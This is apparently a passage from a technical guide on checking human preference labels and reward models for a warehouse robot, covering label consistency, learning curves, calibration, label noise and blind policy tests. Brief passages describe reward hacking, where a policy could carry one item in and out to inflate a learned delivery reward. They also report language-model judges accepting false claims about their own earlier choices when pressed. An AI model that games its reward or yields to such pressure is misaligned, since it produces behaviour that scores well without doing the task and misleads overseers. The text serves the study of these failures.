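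If every label is correct with probability $a = 84\%$ and the correct answers form a consistent order, a triple is circular with probability $a(1-a)$, or 13%. The developers should then expect about 21 circular triples. A count near 40 would suggest that many annotators are guessing, even if the repeated labels pointed to higher accuracy.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes this kind of check for a single annotator, as an alternative to asking the same question twice. The proposal is theoretical, and the warehouse schedule doesn't allow a single-annotator check because the six pairs from any stream go to six different people. Circular triples in the warehouse labels therefore reflect differences in taste as well as inconsistency. For example, three equal-sized groups of annotators could rank the policies A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, with every member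 consistent. Labels from randomly chosen members would then make 33% of the triples circular, more than guessing would.

A weak policy can lower the total number of circular triples and hide guessing. If D loses every comparison, none of the 120 triples that include D can be circular, so even if annotators guessed on every other comparison, the total would be only about 10 out of 160. The developers should therefore also count the 40 triples of A, B and C separately, where guessing would produce about 10 circular ones. A low count there is evidence against guessing, but it can't rule out a shared bias, because annotators who always choose the faster robot never produce a circular triple.

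## How many labels are enough, and how to check them

Repeated labels and circular triples show how consistent the 360 judgements are, but not whether there are enough of them to train a reward model. Published figures are a poor guide because the number needed depends on the size of the reward model, the variety of the recorded behaviour and the share of wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues found 700 human labels per task enough for their simulated robots, but the warehouse might need more or fewer.

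### Why no single number suffices

A linear reward model for the warehouse could use four weights, one each for orders delivered, items dropped, near-collisions and needless stops. The 240 pairs would then provide 60 per weight. A network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,569 weights, or about 23 per pair. It can still learn something if the fitting is regularized, but many settings of its weights fit the labels equally well and give different rewards for new behaviour.

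*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) expresses this problem as a complexity term in the error, which is large when labels are few. If annotators are the bottleneck, the paper recommends putting more effort into each comparison by having people pick the best of several candidates. It gives $\log_2 N$ as the number of comparisons needed to find the best of $N$, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes $N-1$ comparisons. Finding the best of four warehouse episodes this way would therefore take three comparisons, not two.

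Variety matters because rare situations get few labels. The blocked loading bay, which occurs in one stream in 20, would appear in about two of the 40 streams, so the reward model would learn about it from only 12 pairs.

The number of rows in a dataset can also overstate how much feedback people gave. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used ratings that 50 people gave while watching agents learn. It turned every ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds of feedback, into 45 pairs. This improved the reward models when the feedback was good, but each set of 45 pairs still came from only ten human ratings.

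The effect of wrong labels is easier to calculate. If annotators prefer episode 1 with probability $P$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random, episode 1 wins a share

$$P' = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed at random, the preferred episode's lead over 50% is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. For close pairs the sampling noise hardly changes, so detecting the lead takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many with 10% of labels reversed, 2.8 times with 20%, and 25 times with 40%.

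### What 100 and 500 pairs achieved

In 2023, Kim and colleagues released some of the best-known human labels for simulated control, along with a reward model called the Preference Transformer. Experts compared segments of 100 steps, following written criteria. Two sets of recordings, one of a hopping robot and one of a walking robot, both made during training, have 500 labelled pairs each, and the other sets have 100 each.

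Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, trained policies from these labels, first unchanged and then with some reversed at random. They compared the Preference Transformer, which uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with their own method, SARA, which rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred segments as a group. The table gives average scores over eight training runs, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

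| Recordings | Pairs | True reward | Preference Transformer: 0%, 20%, 40% reversed | SARA: 0%, 20%, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, from training | 500 | 92 | 74, 50, 59 | 85, 83, 66 |
| Walker, from training | 500 | 78 | 74, 72, 62 | 78, 76, 68 |
| Hopper, with expert runs | 100 | 81 | 90, 68, 53 | 80, 85, 83 |
| Walker, with expert runs | 100 | 108 | 110, 109, 94 | 108, 108, 109 |

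With the original labels, the Preference Transformer matched or beat the true reward on the two sets with 100 pairs but fell short on the two with 500. This is probably due more to the recordings than to the labels. The policies learned from fixed recordings, and an algorithm that stays close to expert recordings can do well even with a poor reward. On the hopper with expert runs, the Preference Transformer's reward had a correlation of −0.09 with the true reward, yet its policy scored 90. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that a Bradley-Terry reward can outperform the true reward on such data, but that is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero.

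The effect of label errors is also less clear than their summary implies. They report that competing methods lost up to 73% of their score at error rates up to 20%. The 73% figure comes from one method, whose score on one dataset fell from 108 to 29. The same method scored 55 with 40% of labels reversed, so much of the fall must be variation between runs. SARA's scores were still steadier overall than those of the competing methods.

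One hundred pairs can therefore be enough to train a policy from good recordings. The warehouse developers, however, want to optimise the reward freely in a simulator, and these results don't show that a reward learned from 100 pairs is safe to use that way.

### Starting with a small reward model

A small reward model needs fewer labels, and people can read it. Bewley and colleagues compared neural networks with decision trees of about 20 leaves on three simulated aircraft-handling tasks, using 1,000 synthetic preferences. Agents trained on the trees' rewards typically lost 4% to 12% of the gap between performance with the true reward and random behaviour, while those trained on the networks' rewards lost at most 1.4%. Cutting the preferences to a quarter caused no major drop in performance for either, and the trees' disadvantage mostly shrank as data became scarcer or noisier.

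Reading one tree revealed a fault that a test score would have hidden. In a task that involved following another aircraft, the tree had correctly learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50. But the ideal following distance was 20, and the smallest distance in any of the tree's rules was 43.3, so its rules didn't distinguish the ideal distance from one twice as large.

The warehouse developers can read their four weights even more easily. The weight on orders should be positive and the other three negative. If an order is worth 0.5 and a near-collision −1, one near-collision cancels two orders, and the developers can ask whether the annotators would accept that. A positive weight on near-collisions would probably mean that annotators prefer the fast policy, A, for its deliveries and the model can't separate the effect of deliveries from that of near-collisions.

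A linear model can't represent a preference that depends on a combination, such as minding a drop more when it blocks an aisle. It also can't account for anything the log omits. The developers should move to a network only if it predicts new streams better.

### Drawing a learning curve from a pilot

A learning curve shows how a model's test error falls as it trains on more labels. The developers can treat the first 20 streams as a pilot, which gives 120 pairs and takes 2.5 hours of annotators' time. They set aside four streams for testing and train on 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the rest, chosen at random. They repeat this with many random choices and with each group of four streams as the test set, then average the results. These losses are invented, and guessing would again give a loss of 0.69.

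| Training streams | Pairs | Minutes of labelling | Loss per label, linear model | Loss per label, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 24 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 48 | 60 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 96 | 120 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Loss is a better measure than accuracy here, because accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. For a simple model with $d$ weights that suits the data, theory says that the expected loss after $n$ labels is about

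$$L(n) = L_\infty + \frac{d}{2n}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss with unlimited labels. With $d = 4$, the linear results fit $L_\infty = 0.50$. The formula predicts 0.51 at 240 pairs, so the second half of the study would barely improve the linear model. The network is still improving quickly, and the formula doesn't apply to it.

The curve can flatten even when the model is poor. The reasoning that put the best possible accuracy between 73% and 84% also puts the best possible loss between 0.37 and 0.44. The linear model's loss levels off above that range, so the model is missing something that annotators respond to. Fixing this requires another feature or a more flexible model rather than more labels of the same kind.

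The developers should write down a stopping rule before the pilot. They could stop labelling for the reward model when doubling the labels would lower the loss by less than 0.01 and the ranking of the policies no longer changes. The linear model is close to that point after the pilot, but the other 120 pairs are still useful for ranking the policies and for the checks below.

A team comparing kinds of feedback should put human time on the horizontal axis. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the measured time per query, because preferences take longer to give than the sparse labels it compares them with. After 20 minutes of feedback, preferences led to considerably better performance. On a separate safety measure, however, only the method that also collected justifications did clearly better than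 the others after 40 minutes. The warehouse developers should draw a second curve for pairs that involve near-collisions, since the overall curve could flatten while the model still handles safety badly.

With automatic labels, results can stop improving at a small number of labels per batch. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), five labels per batch gave the worst results on four simulated robot tasks, but 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results. A vision-language model supplied the labels, so results may level off at a different number with human labels.

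Random subsets are better than taking labels in the order they arrived, because annotators' standards may change. A chronological curve would mix the effect of any such drift with the effect of more labels. Ji and Chen found that people gave very different ratings to similar behaviour over a session, perhaps because they first rewarded exploration and later expected results. Their evidence is a map of image features, which may not show differences that people noticed.

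### Keeping streams together

For the full study, the developers divide the 40 streams into five folds, each with 8 streams (48 pairs). They train on four folds, test on the fifth, and rotate until every pair has been in the test fold once. If a pair has a second label, it stays in the same fold as the first.

Splitting the pairs at random would make the test too easy. Each episode appears in three pairs, so about 96% of the episodes in test pairs would also appear in training pairs. If annotators preferred A's episode to B's and B's to C's on stream 17, a flexible model could memorise those three episodes and predict A over C without learning anything about driving.

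The uncertainty calculation also has to account for pairs that come from the same stream. If the model is right on 75% of 240 independent pairs, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. But the six pairs from one stream share four episodes, so an unusual stream can produce several errors. If the correlation between errors on the same stream is 0.2, the variance doubles and the standard error becomes 4 points.

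Resampling whole streams accounts for the correlation between test results from the same stream without having to estimate it. A program draws 40 streams at random with replacement, keeps all the test results from each, and recalculates the accuracy. It repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the accuracies gives an interval. The interval doesn't include the variation that would come from choosing different annotators, because the same six people judged every stream.

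### Simple predictors and an unseen policy

A reward model is worth having only if it predicts the labels better than simpler methods do. The most obvious method is to choose the episode with more orders completed. Another is to give each policy a single score, regardless of what happens in the episode. Episode length should also be tested wherever episodes can end early, but it predicts nothing in the warehouse, where all episodes are equally long.

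New streams still show the same four policies. To test the model on an unfamiliar policy, the developers leave out policy A, train on the 120 pairs without it, and test on the 120 that include it. They then do the same for B, C and D. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Predictor | New streams | Unseen policy, average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 50% | 50% |
| More orders completed | 68% | 68% |
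| Policy identity | 66% | 50% |
| Linear reward model | 75% | 71% |
| Network | 74% | 60% |

The network does as well as the linear model on policies it saw in training, but worse than counting orders on an unseen policy. It may have learned to identify each policy by its driving style and predict from how often that policy wins. Part of the drop could come from having fewer training pairs, so the developers should also train on 120 pairs from 20 streams with all four policies and test on the other 20 streams.

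The individual results matter as well as the average. D loses most of its pairs, so predictions about it should be easy. If A is the only policy that drives close to the shelves, leaving it out removes nearly all the near-collisions from training. Poor accuracy on A would then show that the labels are little help in predicting preferences about future policies with that fault. For a stricter test, the developers can train on the 96 pairs without A from 32 streams and test on the 24 pairs with A from the other 8 streams, so that no test episode appears in training.

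Even the linear model's 7-point lead over counting orders is uncertain. If the two predictors disagree on 30% of the pairs, the 95% interval for the lead is about 0 to 14 points, and resampling by stream would probably widen it. So 240 pairs may be too few to show that the fitted reward beats a count of orders, even if they are enough to fit its four weights.

People don't always prefer the clip with the higher score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true return because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy. The interface showed each clip's return to help with close calls, so some labels may reflect that number rather than the robot's behavior. This is another reason to keep scores off the warehouse display.

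### Checking calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people make the predicted choices. The developers can sort the 240 test predictions by confidence, divide them into three groups of 80, and compare the average prediction in each group with how often annotators chose the predicted episode. The standard error for each group is about 5 percentage points, so this check can only detect large calibration errors.

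If the model predicts that annotators will choose the favoured episode 90% of the time, but they choose it only 75% of the time, the predicted score gap is 2.2 when their choices imply a gap of 1.1. Halving all the scores would correct this without changing their order. The correction matters if the developers add another term to the reward, such as a penalty for energy use, because the preference score would otherwise have twice the influence it should.

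Even when a reward model is well calibrated, the resulting policy still needs testing. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that calibration error had a rank correlation with policy quality of only 0.17 when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.06 when it was used for reinforcement learning. This is plausible because rescaling a reward can fix its calibration without changing the best policy.

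### Errors that accuracy barely shows

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of those comparisons, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. In 21% of all swaps, the worker's justification described the content of the rejected answer. In another 34.5% it described the answer the worker had actually chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either answer.

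The experiment suggests that annotators are poor at catching recording errors. If the warehouse software confused left with right, people might not notice when shown their recorded answers. The attention checks would reveal the error, because the software would keep recording the robot that never moves as the preferred one. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong or that people would choose differently a second time, because the swap came after the choice.

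Wu also told fifteen language models, acting as judges, that they had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the models had given no reasons for their first choice, four accepted it significantly more often, with one rising from 1.5% to 52%. Acceptance was far higher when the models were urged to reconsider, with a median of 91% among the thirteen that had a clean test.

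In a third experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 human comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data. The table shows how much accuracy fell for the smaller of two models. The last column is calculated from the formula for $P'$ above and is not a result from the paper.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in points | Score gap learned where the true gap is 1 |
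|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0 |

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay high while the margin between the scores shrinks. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average margin for the smaller model, while the larger model required 33%. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model also scored a different answer higher on 11% of test pairs, though some of these changes could be ordinary variation between training runs.

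The harm also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. If people err mainly on close pairs, the overall error rate would understate the harm. However, Wu's evidence that weak preferences are the easiest to overturn comes from the language models, not the human annotators.

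A smaller margin doesn't necessarily harm a policy, so Wu also ran a best-of-$N$ test. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from up to 64, and the reward model trained on unaltered labels then scored the selected answers. Selecting with that clean model raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were reversed and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are pure noise. No people rated the answers, and the clean model scored its own selections.

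Every reward model's own scores kept rising as $N$ grew, even those of the model trained on noise. This was inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising learned reward is therefore not evidence that the policy has improved.

Wu measured accuracy on unaltered test labels. In a real project the test labels contain errors too, so measured accuracy would fall further, but the team would have no accuracy figure from clean labels to compare it with. Agreement on repeated labels is more sensitive to label errors. Reversing 10% of the warehouse labels at random would lower the expected agreement between annotators from 73% to about 65%. The developers could look for such a drop after changing the software or the instructions. Wu's experiments all used text, so label errors could reduce accuracy by quite a different amount for videos of robots.

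### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Wen and colleagues examined the link between accuracy and policy quality directly. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. For a policy $\pi$ trained on a copy, they measured the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

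$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $\pi^*$ a policy trained on the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-$N$ selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for correlations of that size. But reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Judging by the reported ranks, the most accurate model led to the best policy in fewer than half the cases with reinforcement learning.

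These experiments also used text, but control tasks provide similar evidence. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), learned rewards predicted held-out preferences well, but policies trained on them did very badly under the true reward. In two of the three aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues' trees predicted preferences more accurately than the networks but didn't produce better policies.

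Training pushes a policy toward whatever behaviour scores highest, and the test pairs may not include that behaviour. Suppose the log counts a delivery each time an item enters the packing area. None of the four policies takes an item back out, so the reward model can predict the labels on their episodes well. But a new policy could spend the whole minute carrying one item in and out and earn a very high score.

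Later work suggests that accuracy is more informative when the test resembles the policy's training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared accuracy on prompts from policy training with accuracy on a general benchmark. Benchmark accuracy was a much worse guide to which reward model would improve the policy most, and it correlated negatively with the improvement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a much closer link between accuracy and policy quality for its own benchmark of how well reward models serve individual users. Although both papers concern language models, they support testing the warehouse reward model on streams like those the new policy will face. The new policy's own behaviour is still the harder test.

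### Training a policy and judging it blind

The last check is to train a policy, E, on the learned reward and ask people whether it is better than the best existing policy. The developers run both policies on the same new streams. Annotators compare the episodes without knowing which policy produced which, with sides balanced as before.

If people truly prefer E's episodes 70% of the time, 40 pairs give about a 70% chance of a significant result, and 80 pairs give about 94%. The larger test takes 100 minutes of annotators' time. Some of the annotators should be new, because the original six can't show whether other people share their preferences.

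A second comparison tests whether the preference labels were worth collecting. The developers train another policy, F, to maximise only the number of orders completed, and have people compare E with F. If people don't prefer E, using the order count as the reward would have worked as well.

The developers should also record the reward model's prediction for each new pair before anyone judges it. If the model predicts that E will win 95% of the pairs and people choose E in only 55%, the policy has probably learned behaviour that the reward model overvalues. Watching the pairs with the largest errors should reveal that behaviour. The developers can then add the new labels to the training data, but they need to test the next policy on fresh streams.
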